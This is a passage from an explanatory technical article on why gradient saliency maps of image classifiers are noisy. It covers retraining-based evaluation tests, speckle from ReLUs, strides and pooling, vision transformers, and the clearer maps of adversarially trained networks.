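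The kind of leakage in the theorem can't produce a negative DiffROAR score. In the ten-number example, the top half of the ranking is the five possible places for the signal, so it always includes the signal and the bottom half never does. A network trained on the top half would reach 100% accuracy and one trained on the bottom half 50%, for a DiffROAR of +50 points. Even if only the top-ranked number were kept, it would be the signal in a fifth of the images, so accuracy would be 60%, compared with 50% for the bottom-ranked number. The negative scores need some further explanation, which may lie partly in the test.

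### What retraining tests can get wrong

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A perfect map marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The retrained network still classifies every image correctly from the position of the blank, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score. They found considerable leakage of this kind for popular attribution methods on real images, and propose filling the removed pixels with a noisy mixture of their neighbours to make the gap harder to detect.

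Shah and colleagues address a related worry, that their results might depend on filling the removed pixels with zeros. They got the same results on CIFAR-10 with random noise instead. But this doesn't answer Rong and colleagues' objection, because a network can probably learn to recognise a region of random noise as easily as a black one.

A second problem is that the retrained network's accuracy depends heavily on whether the removed pixels are scattered or in one block. A network can fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not if the neighbours are missing too. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of the pixels from photographs of birds, without using any map to choose them. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, and 28% when they formed one randomly chosen rectangle. With 90% of the pixels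 removed, accuracy was 62% and 5%, respectively.

ROAR therefore penalises a map for being speckled, however accurately it reflects the network. Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring the maps before the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with the filling method of Rong and colleagues. The penalty may also partly explain why averaging squared gradients did so well in the table. Hooker and colleagues noticed that this method seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image.

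DiffROAR is less vulnerable to this problem because both of its datasets come from the same map, but it can still be affected. It keeps pixels instead of removing them, which favors scattered pixels. If the brightest tenth of the pixels cluster on the owl and the dimmest tenth are spread across the frame, the dim ones may show more of the whole picture. DiffROAR would then be negative even though the bright pixels were on the right object. Ruling this out would require measuring how clustered the two sets are.

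Shah and colleagues say the main limitation of both tests is that they judge one network by training another. The tests also have trouble with redundancy. If every pixel of an image is positive in one class and negative in the other, any single pixel reveals the class, so all pixel rankings do equally well. Shah's team built BlockMNIST because a test on photographs couldn't settle the matter.

### Why the random patch was not dark

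Leakage predicts little gradient on the random patch, because no training image had anything informative in that corner, just as no image in BlockMNIST-Top had a digit at the bottom. Yet the patch received gradient, while the pattern block received hardly any. The experiments used different measurements, images and networks, and each difference could have contributed to the different results.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* first showed that the gradient on the patch was not zero, while Shah and colleagues examined whether the pattern block was bright compared with the digit. A region with a twentieth of the digit's gradient would fit both descriptions. This can't be the full explanation, because some of the patch's gradient was among the stronger values in the map.

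The patch was dense random texture, while the pattern block was mostly black with a few thin lines. If gradient reaches the pixels through active ReLUs, a texture that activates more ReLUs gives the gradient more paths. The patch was also small and bordered the photograph on two sides, so even a pixel in its far corner feeds some of the same deeper-layer units as the photograph. These units respond to objects, and some of the object's gradient can reach the patch through them. However, the units of a ResNet-18 take input from even larger regions, and its pattern block still went dark in the saliency map.

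Training may matter most. Neither the patch nor the pattern block of BlockMNIST-Top ever changes, so by the argument in the previous section, a random remainder of the starting weights should survive on both. Whether it is visible depends on how large the other derivatives become. Shah and colleagues found that gradients on four ordinary image datasets were at least ten times larger after training than before. If this is also true of BlockMNIST-Top, a remainder of the original size would be no more than a tenth as bright as the digit. Their usual training recipe also includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, including those the loss doesn't affect. The published details of the random-patch network mention no weight decay, and its task was much harder.

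In the same comparison, the gradients after training were uncorrelated with those before. Shah and colleagues conclude from this that random starting weights are not the general cause of poor maps, which is probably right for most of the gradient. But the correlation would also vanish if the first layer kept its random filters while the later layers learned to combine them differently, and the map would then still be a mixture of random filters.

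Training the small network on BlockMNIST-Top, or a ResNet-18 on images with the random patch, would show how much each difference matters. The results are compatible, because leakage may not be the only way for gradient to reach uninformative pixels.

### An owl that may sit anywhere in the frame

A photo classifier has to recognise an owl on the left or right of the image, near or far away. If the classifier behaves like the networks trained on BlockMNIST, its gradient map for one owl photo will also highlight places where owls appear in other photos.

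In the invented example from the first section, the owl covered 30% of the frame and received 45% of the gradient. Suppose part of the gradient is leakage, spread evenly over the frame, and the rest falls on the owl. The owl then gets 30% of the leakage and all of the rest, which adds up to about 45% if 79% of the gradient is leakage (0.79 × 30% + 21%). A map can therefore consist mostly of leakage and still be visibly denser over the owl.

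Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so leakage should be stronger there. When the owl sits at the left edge of a photograph, the foliage in the middle should on average be brighter in the saliency map than the foliage in the far corners. Averaging the maps of many such photographs would test this and also remove most of the speckle.

A bright patch over leaves would then mean that owl-like marks there would change the score, not that the leaves are evidence for an owl. To test these two explanations, one could paint faint owl eyes over the leaves in one copy of the photograph and replace the leaves with plain sky in another. If leakage explains the bright patch, the eyes should raise the owl logit. If the network has learned that owls sit in trees, removing the leaves should lower it. Both explanations could be true of the same network.

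Leakage explains how gradient can spread over the frame to the wrong places, but not why neighbouring pixels differ sharply. In the theorem, the leaked gradient repeats the signal's pattern, so a smooth pattern would leave a smooth copy. An owl's possible positions overlap, unlike the blocks in the theorem, so the copies would also overlap and might blur into something unrecognisable, which could look diffuse without any speckle.

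## Replacing the ReLU: fine speckle that comes from the architecture

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* examines whether the activation function causes the speckle. The researchers trained networks that differed only in how sharply this function bends, from a well-rounded curve to the true ReLU, and measured the speckle in the gradient maps. On average, sharper bends gave more speckle. Max-pooling layers and filters that move more than one pixel at a time, both common in image classifiers, also produce fine patterns.

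### A number for speckle

To measure speckle, the researchers break a map down into waves. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of times it rises and falls across the image, and its power grows with the square of its height. They define the expected frequency of a map as the average of these frequencies, weighted by power:

expected frequency = Σ (frequency × share of the total power at that frequency).

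Suppose a strip of eight pixels contains a slow wave of height 1 that rises and falls once. Its expected frequency is 1. Now add a pattern that alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 from pixel to pixel, which makes four cycles over the strip. The mean square of the slow wave is 0.5 and that of the alternation is 0.25, so the wave has two thirds of the power and the alternation has one third. The expected frequency rises to 1 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 2. An alternation between +1 and −1 would raise it to 3.

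For a real map, the researchers first replace each derivative with its rank within the map, so that derivatives of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.2 become 1, 2 and 3. This prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the result, but gives faint speckle on a dark sky as much weight as bright speckle on the owl. They then average the power over all directions in the image and over 1,000 images.

### From a sharp bend to neighbouring pixels

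Suppose a filter slides over a slightly grainy sky, and its outputs at four neighbouring positions are 0.01, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.01. These numbers are nearly equal, but the ReLU's slope is 1 for the positive ones and 0 for the negative ones. If the same gradient arrives at all four units, it passes through the first and third but not the second and fourth, so the derivatives alternate between that gradient and zero. A rounded ReLU has a slope of about 0.5 at all four positions, so the derivatives are nearly equal.

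In a more general argument, the researchers try to connect how fast the map varies from pixel to pixel with how fast the score varies as a pixel's value changes, which Mehrpanah and colleagues had studied. They use an approximation for very wide networks, in which the score resembles a weighted sum of similarities between the photograph and the training images. For ReLU networks, the similarity has a sharp peak, like e^(−|d|), where d is the difference between two images. Smoother activation functions give a rounder peak, which the researchers illustrate with e^(−d²).

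Suppose that across a row of four pixels, the photograph goes from darker than a training image to brighter, with differences of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The sharp peak has slopes of 0.74, 0.90, −0.90 and −0.74 at these pixels, and the round peak has slopes of 0.55, 0.20, −0.20 and −0.55. With the sharp peak, the derivative jumps by 1.81 between the two middle pixels, although the photograph hardly changes there. A jump contains waves of all frequencies, including the highest, so it appears in the map as fine detail.

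The researchers' experiments are better evidence than their theorem. The proof applies the similarity to each pixel separately, while the approximation compares whole images. If d is the distance between whole images, each pixel's derivative is its own difference times a factor that all pixels share. In the example, both peaks would then give derivatives in the ratio 3 : 1 : −1 : −3, and the scaled maps would be identical. With many training images the maps could still differ, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The researchers also acknowledge that they assume without proof that networks learn spatially smooth features, and that their assumptions leave out sharp edges in photographs.

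### Training with a rounded ReLU

In practice, the researchers replaced the ReLU with the SoftPlus function,

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βz)).

A larger β makes SoftPlus bend more sharply, and it approaches the ReLU as β goes to infinity. At z = 0, where the ReLU returns 0, SoftPlus returns 0.77 for β = 0.9 and 0.007 for β = 100.

They trained plain convolutional networks, three to five layers deep, on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet). They used Imagenette at two sizes, about 112 and 224 pixels wide, and repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds per dataset. In all four cases, the average expected frequency rose with β, although individual runs varied. On Imagenette, it was 0.202 for β = 0.9 and 0.390 for the true ReLU. (The paper multiplies all these values by 10,000.)

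ReLU networks learn faster, so the researchers stopped training each network once it reached a fixed validation accuracy (80% on Fashion-MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on Imagenette). This makes the comparison fairer, but the measurements come from rather weak classifiers. When they trained Imagenette networks for about 200 passes through the data, sharper activation functions still gave more fine detail, but the trend was less clear. The networks with smoother activation functions also ended up less accurate, so some of the difference between the fully trained networks may come from what they learned rather than directly from the shape of the bend.

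Making the networks deeper hardly changed the speckle. This is evidence against shattered gradients as the main cause, since shattering increases quickly with depth in plain networks, though the main experiments used no more than five layers. Skip connections, which reduce shattering, slightly increased the speckle. Batch normalisation increased it considerably, possibly because it centres each unit's input near zero, where the ReLU bends, so neighbouring positions more often fall on opposite sides of the bend. Networks with a rounded ReLU had less speckle than those with the true ReLU, with or without these components.

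Adding noise to the training images made almost no difference. Smilkov and colleagues, by contrast, found that it made gradient maps cleaner, but they judged the maps by eye and used other networks.

### The explanation gap

Someone who can't retrain a network can still smooth its map, but the smoothed map describes a smoother substitute, such as the blurred network behind SmoothGrad. The researchers call the difference between the two networks' gradients the explanation gap. It is the squared length of ∇f − ∇f̃, summed over the images, where f is the original network's score and f̃ is the substitute's. For the zigzag score in the gazelle section, the network's derivative always differs by 10.24 from SmoothGrad's average of about 3, so the gap is about 105 at every point.

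The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition. Most smoothing methods don't give an explicit formula for the substitute, so the researchers use the change in expected frequency as a stand-in for the gap. The table shows the expected frequency of four kinds of map. (Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network.)

| Network | Training data | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
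|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, ReLU | Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.396 | 0.293 |
| Plain network, β = 0.9 | Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.253 | 0.133 |

SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency of the plain ReLU network's map by 0.104, which is also its estimated gap. Replacing the ReLU with a rounded version before training lowers the expected frequency by 0.188 without any gap, because the smoother map is the actual gradient of the new network. But this helps only if people use the new network, because its map doesn't explain the old one, which may respond to different features.

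The ResNet-50 also has ReLUs, and its batch normalisation should add speckle, yet its expected frequency is well below that of the plain ReLU network. The two networks also differ in depth, training data and accuracy, so the ReLU's bend is not the only thing that affects the frequency.

The change in expected frequency can also be small when two maps differ greatly. A power spectrum doesn't record where in the image a pattern lies, so moving the whole map sideways, from the owl to the leaves, would give a gap of zero. Integrated Gradients has an estimated gap of less than 0.01 for the plain ReLU network, even though it averages derivatives along a whole path.

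### Filters that move two pixels at a time

Convolutional classifiers shrink the image as it passes through the layers, often by moving a filter two pixels at a time, called a stride of 2. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explain how such filters can create regular patterns in the gradient. Take a filter of width 3 with equal weights:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, y₂ = x₃ + x₄ + x₅, y₃ = x₅ + x₆ + x₇.

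If a gradient of 1 arrives at each output, x₃ gets 2 because it feeds both y₁ and y₂, while x₄ gets 1. Away from the edges, the derivatives are 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so one row reads 4, 2, 4, 2 and the next reads 2, 1, 2, 1. Some pixels therefore have four times the derivative of others, even in a uniform photograph. Adding a second layer of the same kind gives 3, 2, 3, 1 along a row, and in two dimensions the largest derivative is nine times the smallest.

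A network can learn weights that even this out. With weights of 1, 2 and 1, x₃ gets 1 + 1 and x₄ gets 2. But Odena and colleagues report that it is hard for image-generating networks, which use the same operation in the forward direction, to avoid the pattern completely. Covering every pixel equally also doesn't guarantee an even gradient. A filter of width 2 with weights 1 and −1 and a stride of 2 covers every pixel once, but the gradients are 1, −1, 1, −1.

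Most of their experiments concern image generators, but one tests a classifier's gradients. They trained a generator using the gradients of a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. With a stride of 1, the pattern was very mild.

The derivatives are correct here as well. A pixel that feeds two outputs does have more effect on the score than its neighbour, but only because of its position on the grid. If the photograph moves one pixel to the right, the grid stays in place, so the pixels with more effect now cover different parts of the owl.

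### Max-pooling and the measurements on ImageNet

A 2 × 2 max-pooling unit passes the whole gradient back to the largest of its four inputs. If the values are 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, the second position gets all of it. If the first value rises to 0.52, the first position gets all of it instead. An average-pooling unit would give each position a quarter of the gradient in both cases. Convolution layers closer to the pixels spread the gradient out again, so a finished map doesn't have three black pixels out of every four.

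Max-pooling produces irregular speckle instead of a grid because the largest value can be anywhere in the block. Odena and colleagues suspected that max-pooling caused the less organised patterns they saw alongside the checkerboards. SmoothGrad can reduce this speckle because noise changes which position holds the maximum, but it can't remove the stride pattern, which is the same in every noisy copy.

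Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet-50 and measured its fine detail at each layer. The detail increased abruptly wherever the network shrinks the image and changed little in between. An untrained ResNet-50 had a similar profile, so the increase doesn't depend on training. When they replaced max-pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling, the checkerboard patterns faded and the fine detail decreased but didn't disappear.

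The same jumps appeared in VGG-16. Max-pooling with a stride of 1, which doesn't shrink the image, added less fine detail than a stride of 2. Increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little further difference.

These results don't fit the ReLU explanation well. The layers between the jumps also contain ReLUs, yet they added little fine detail in ResNet-50 and smoothed the gradient in the trained VGG-16. Both causes may contribute, to different degrees in different networks. Training the same network with each combination of activation function (sharp or rounded) and pooling (max or average) would show how much each matters.

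### Filtering out the fine detail

Muzellec and colleagues regard the fine detail as noise. Their method, FORGrad, removes frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. They choose the cut-off for each network and attribution method by trying many values on 1,280 ImageNet images and keeping the one with the best faithfulness score. This score compares how adding pixels to a blank image in order of rank changes the predicted probability with how removing them from the photograph in the same order changes it. For gradient times input on a ResNet-50, the best cut-off in their illustration was 10 cycles per image, which leaves only details wider than about 11 pixels.

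On 1,280 other images, filtering raised the faithfulness score of ResNet-50's raw gradient from 0.18 to 0.28. A second score, which measures whether removing random sets of pixels lowers the output in proportion to their attribution, hardly changed (0.40 to 0.39).

The researchers chose the cut-off to maximise the first score, so it is unsurprising that the score improved. The score might also favour smooth maps whatever the network does, much as retraining tests penalise speckled ones, so they checked this by scoring random maps. A single smooth blob in a random place got −0.018, and the same pixels scattered over the image got 0.041, so smoothness alone brings no advantage. Smoothness could still help a map that is roughly in the right place, because adding a whole patch of an owl's face gives the network more to recognise than adding the same number of separate pixels.

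They also used the gradient to predict how the score changes after a small change to the image. Filtered gradients predicted this almost as well as unfiltered ones, and the researchers conclude that the fine detail carries no information. That conclusion depends on which image changes are tested. If the toy model's leaf pixels with derivatives of 5 and −5 brighten equally, removing the fine detail doesn't affect the prediction. But if the first brightens by 0.01 and the second darkens by 0.01, the score rises by 0.1, and a gradient without the fine detail doesn't predict that rise.

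The KTH researchers would count FORGrad's smoothing as an explanation gap. Which view is more useful depends on the question. The fine detail is needed to see how individual pixels affect the score, even where that detail comes from a grid of filters, but it isn't needed to see which part of the owl matters.

### Vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers. A typical one cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a fixed matrix to produce a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then mix the tokens, using weights that depend on the image. The patches don't overlap, so uneven coverage can't occur. But each pixel's derivative passes through its own patch's token, so the saliency map can change abruptly at the border between two patches.

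*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports a visible patchwork of this kind for ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. However, the paper's maps show how the pixels of a training image influenced the prediction for another image, not the gradient of a logit.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, study the transformer's input gradient itself. They describe each layer as multiplying its input x by a weight a(x) that depends on the input, as attention does. The derivative of a(x) × x is

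a(x) + a′(x) × x.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight a(x) = 0.5 + 0.01 sin(100x). The weight stays between 0.49 and 0.51, but its derivative a′(x) swings between −1 and 1. Near x = 0.8, the full derivative, a(x) + x a′(x), ranges from about −0.3 to 1.3. Wróbel and colleagues discard the second term because tiny changes to the image can alter it so much. In a ReLU the weight is 0 or 1 and its derivative is zero except at the bend, so this instability comes from attention and other layers whose weights vary smoothly with the input.

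Discarding the term still left a grid-like pattern from the patches and attention layers, which was similar from image to image. Wróbel and colleagues suppress it by computing maps for slightly rotated or shifted copies of the photograph, undoing the rotation or shift in each map, and then averaging them. The owl stays in place across the realigned maps while the grid moves, so averaging weakens the grid.

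Few studies directly measure speckle in transformers' raw gradients. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* reports an expected frequency of 0.222 for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.263 for ResNet-50. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering raised the faithfulness score of a vision transformer's gradient only from 0.09 to 0.10. Both results suggest that fine speckle is weaker in transformers' maps than in those of convolutional networks. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to transformers' lack of max-pooling and strides, although cutting an image into patches amounts to a stride of 16.

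The activation function doesn't seem to be the reason. Vision transformers usually use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. When the KTH researchers trained a ViT-B/16 on Imagenette with each function, the expected frequency was 0.239 with the ReLU and 0.248 with GELU. The difference is small and in the opposite direction from their prediction. They suggest that their theory may not fit transformers.

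In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. They also warn that transformers such as Swin, which restrict attention to small windows, can produce patterns aligned with those windows. But none of their five measures captures spatial frequency, so their benchmark can't show which architecture has the most speckle.

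### The gradient on the leaves remains

Strides and pooling move gradient between neighbouring positions but don't carry it across the frame. The pattern 4, 2, 2, 1 averages 2.25 in every 2 × 2 block, on both the owl and the leaves, so if the owl is on average 1.9 times as bright as the background without the pattern, it is still 1.9 times as bright with it. Max-pooling can shift gradient further in the higher layers, where each position covers more of the photograph. In the last pooling layer of VGG-16, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in a 224-pixel photograph. A shift of that size can carry gradient across the owl's outline, but not into the far corners.

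BlockMNIST gives more direct evidence that the spread has other causes. Gradient maps from the same ResNet-18 design, with the same ReLUs and strides, highlighted the pattern block in one version of the dataset but not in the other.

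## Robustly trained networks: the same architecture gives a clearer map

A gradient spread over the whole image makes a classifier vulnerable to tiny changes in its input. Suppose each of the owl logit's 150,528 derivatives has a size of 0.01. An attacker changes every input by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, lowering those with positive derivatives and raising those with negative ones. Nobody would see the difference, but the logit falls by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 5.9. If only 5% of the derivatives have that size and the rest are zero, the same attack lowers the logit by 0.3.

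An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can lower the logit by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. This is approximate because the derivatives can change as the inputs change. Adversarial training defends against such attacks. Each training step searches for the allowed change that raises the network's error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. This roughly amounts to penalising the sum of the absolute derivatives.

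Shrinking all the derivatives by the same factor would reduce that sum without changing the scaled map. But the logit still has to separate owls from everything else, and the network loses less accuracy by keeping the derivatives that separate the classes best and shrinking the others. The resulting map should be less spread out, even though the training procedure doesn't explicitly target saliency maps.

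Comparing an ordinary network with a robustly trained one of the same architecture also tests the explanation from the previous section. Both have the same ReLUs, strides and pooling layers, so if only the ordinary network has a noisy map, the architecture can't be the whole cause.

### The first comparisons

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradients of ordinary and robustly trained networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the robust networks followed edges and other features that people notice. Before plotting the gradients for the photographs, the researchers only clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the rest.

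These maps show the gradient of the loss instead of the logit. As explained earlier, random variation can dominate the loss gradient when a network is almost certain of its answer. If the ordinary networks were more certain than the robust ones, this could explain some of the contrast between their maps, but not all of it, because later researchers found the same contrast with logits.

These comparisons were made by eye. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautioned that claims about robust networks' agreement with human vision rested mostly on visualisations. It also noted that the effect appeared in networks made robust by other methods.

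Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual impression with a number. They started from a linear classifier that decides by the sign of its score w·x, the weighted sum of the pixels. The smallest change that flips its decision has length

|w·x| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w, the square root of the sum of its squares. They use the same formula, with the gradient in place of w, to measure how closely a map resembles the photograph, and call the result alignment. Take a photograph with an owl pixel of 0.8 and a leaf pixel of 0.1. With weights (1, 0), both the distance and the alignment are 0.8. With weights (1, 2), the score rises from 0.8 to 1.0, but the length of the weights rises to 2.24, so the distance and the alignment fall to 0.45. A large weight on a dark pixel makes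 the classifier easier to fool and its map less like the photograph.

In a deep network, alignment and robustness can differ because the units add constants to their inputs and because the gradient may change between the image and the decision boundary. Etmann's team therefore measured both. They retrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, at seven different strengths, and attacked 1,000 images per network. Median alignment rose with median robustness. It also rose across 16 networks for handwritten digits, but levelled off among the most robust ones. None of these networks were trained on attacked images, so clearer maps aren't specific to adversarial training.

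Alignment, though, measures resemblance to the whole photograph, so a map that reproduced every leaf would score very well. These results therefore don't show that the gradient moved from the background to the object. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, partly because the numerator of alignment, like gradient times input, leaves out any pixel coded as zero.

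Robust networks' maps also change much less when noise is added to the image. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared a GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 with robust versions of both on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the figure in the gazelle experiment, and compared the maps before and after. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. The robust networks' maps were on average about 36 times as similar as the ordinary networks' maps. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the ordinary networks' average must have been below 0.03, which means the noise reordered their pixels almost completely. Robust training removes much of the fluctuation that Smilkov and colleagues suspected of causing the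 speckle.

### Why attacks on single pixels favour sparse gradients

How training limits the attacker affects the map. Suppose an owl raises pixel x1 by 1 and, because owls sit in trees, raises a leaf pixel x2 by 0.5. A linear score w1x1 + w2x2 has to rise by 1 when an owl is present. The weights (1, 0) achieve this, and so do (0.8, 0.4), since 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.

An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can move the score by up to ε × (|w1| + |w2|). This is ε for the weights (1, 0) and 1.2ε for (0.8, 0.4), so training against this attacker favours (1, 0), which makes the leaf black in the map. If ε instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the attacker can move the score by up to ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. This is ε for (1, 0) but about 0.89ε for (0.8, 0.4), so training favours (0.8, 0.4), which makes the leaf half as bright as the owl.

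Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes. Often many classifiers are equally accurate, and the theorem describes which of them training selects. As the number of training images and hidden units grows, and the attack limit and the weight decay shrink together at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that makes as few errors as possible. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest value of

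average sum of absolute derivatives + α × complexity.

Here complexity is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network could produce the same function, and α is the ratio of weight decay to attack limit. (Strictly, the theorem guarantees this only for some subsequence of the networks.)

For a linear classifier, the expression becomes |w1| + |w2| + α‖w‖. In the owl example, the best weights are still (1, 0) when α is 1. When α is 4, they are about (0.85, 0.31), because the Euclidean term is smaller when the weight is spread across both pixels. Strong enough weight decay can therefore make the weights less sparse.

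A two-dimensional experiment shows this selection. The training set was 1,000 points scattered over a square, with those in the central region labelled by coin flip, so every decision boundary there was equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a wiggly boundary. Training against changes to single coordinates produced a simpler one that ran mostly parallel to the axes. Since the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, only one of the two derivatives was large. Training against changes of limited Euclidean size also produced a simple boundary, but it was roughly diagonal, so both derivatives were large.

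The proof doesn't cover deep networks or, strictly, the usual form of adversarial training. It concerns a variant that penalises how far the score can move within the allowed limit, which is equivalent to the usual form only for particular loss functions. In the experiments, both gave similar results. A more important limitation for the owl is that the theorem predicts that few derivatives will be large, but not where they will be, so a handful of bright specks in the leaves would also satisfy it.

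### What the sparsity measurements show

Lunk and colleagues tested whether deep networks behave in the same way by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different attack limits, using five random seeds for each. Networks trained with small limits had accuracy on unaltered images close to that of ordinarily trained networks, but the sum of their absolute derivatives was much lower and more of their derivatives fell below fixed thresholds. Pretrained ResNet-50s for ImageNet showed the same pattern.

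The count below a threshold also rises when all the derivatives merely shrink in proportion, so the researchers added a measure that doesn't depend on scale, Hoyer sparsity:

(√d − S/L) / (√d − 1),

where d is the number of derivatives, S the sum of their absolute values and L their Euclidean length. It is 0 if all derivatives have the same size and 1 if only one differs from zero. In the opening example, the gradient with 5% of its derivatives at 0.01 and the rest at zero scores 0.78.

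Hoyer sparsity increased with the attack limit for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changing the weight decay alone had little effect. Training against changes of limited Euclidean length lowered the sum of the derivatives but did not increase Hoyer sparsity, which fell slightly as the limit grew. These results agree with the linear example and are good evidence that the type of attack produces the sparsity.

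The maps are sparse only compared with those from ordinarily trained networks. For two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, the researchers report a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after their variant of it. Independent random numbers from a normal distribution would score about 0.2. In the robust ResNet-50 with a limit of 1/255, most derivatives were very close to zero, but few were exactly zero.

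Sparsity also can't be the only reason robust networks have clear maps. By the argument above, penalising the Euclidean length of the gradient shouldn't favour sparse gradients, yet it made the maps in Etmann's experiments more like the photographs. Clear maps also appear after adversarial training with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation. A map can evidently become recognisable without concentrating on fewer pixels, if neighbouring derivatives become more alike.

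### Changes that lead out of the space of photographs

Natural photographs lie on a manifold, a thin and possibly curved part of the space of possible images. Setting an image's 150,528 numbers at random almost always gives static. Some small changes to a photograph of an owl stay on the manifold, such as making the whole bird slightly darker, while others lead off it, such as brightening every second pixel. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a gradient looks like the object when the network hardly responds to changes that lead off the manifold.

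Suppose u and v are neighbouring pixels that always have the same value in photographs, and the owl score is 5u − v. For every photograph this equals 4u. The gradient is (5, −1), which consists of two parts at right angles to each other:

(5, −1) = (2, 2) + (3, −3).

The part (2, 2) points along the manifold, where both pixels change together, and the part (3, −3) points off it. A network with the score 2u + 2v would have a smooth map, but it would give each unaltered photograph exactly the same score as the first network does, so no test on those photographs could distinguish the two.

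Srinivas's team define two quantities. On-manifold gradient alignment depends on the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. In the example, the squared length is 9 + 9 = 18 for the off-manifold part and 25 + 1 = 26 for the whole gradient, so the share is 18/26 = 0.69. Relative off-manifold robustness is the ratio of the average squared change in the score caused by the off-manifold part of the noise to that caused by all of the noise. A low ratio means that the network is robust off the manifold. With independent noise of standard deviation σ on each pixel, the changes are 18σ² and 26σ², so the ratio is again 0.69.

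Their theorem states that the two ratios are always equal for normally distributed noise as σ approaches zero. This is because a tiny change moves the score by the gradient times the change, so the average squared movement is σ² times the gradient's squared length. Both ratios therefore measure the same property of the gradient. The theorem doesn't show that robust training lowers the ratio, which would explain the clear maps.

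The researchers support that claim with an argument but not a full proof. Suppose training penalises the squared length of the gradient, as in Etmann's experiments. The ordinary loss depends only on how the network scores the training photographs, and both networks above score them identically. Moving from (5, −1) to (2, 2) therefore lowers the penalty from 26 to 8 without changing the ordinary loss. Shrinking the gradient further, for example to (1, 1), would halve the scores and make the classes harder to separate. The penalty therefore removes the off-manifold part of the gradient but not the part along the manifold, which the network needs to separate the classes. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so a random off-manifold part can persist, like the random remainder on the constant patch described earlier.

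### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. To estimate which changes stay on the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and then reconstructs it. They took the 128 directions in which the reconstruction can vary as the manifold's directions at that image, and counted the rest of the image's 3,072 directions as off-manifold. They then trained ResNet-18s with a gradient penalty, with noise, or with adversarial training under a Euclidean limit, each at many strengths. For each network, they measured how far changes of each kind, at a fixed size, moved the output.

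To measure clarity, they used a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise from images step by step. Such a model can estimate which small change would make an image more typical of real ones. They compared a picture of this change with the classifier's gradient, using a similarity measure that is based on another network's activations and matches human judgements well.

| Regime | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Gradient map |
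|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | strong at first, then falling | roughly constant | high | noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | weak | roughly constant | high | most like the diffusion model's picture |
| Excessive robustness | weak | falling | falls steeply | less recognisable again |

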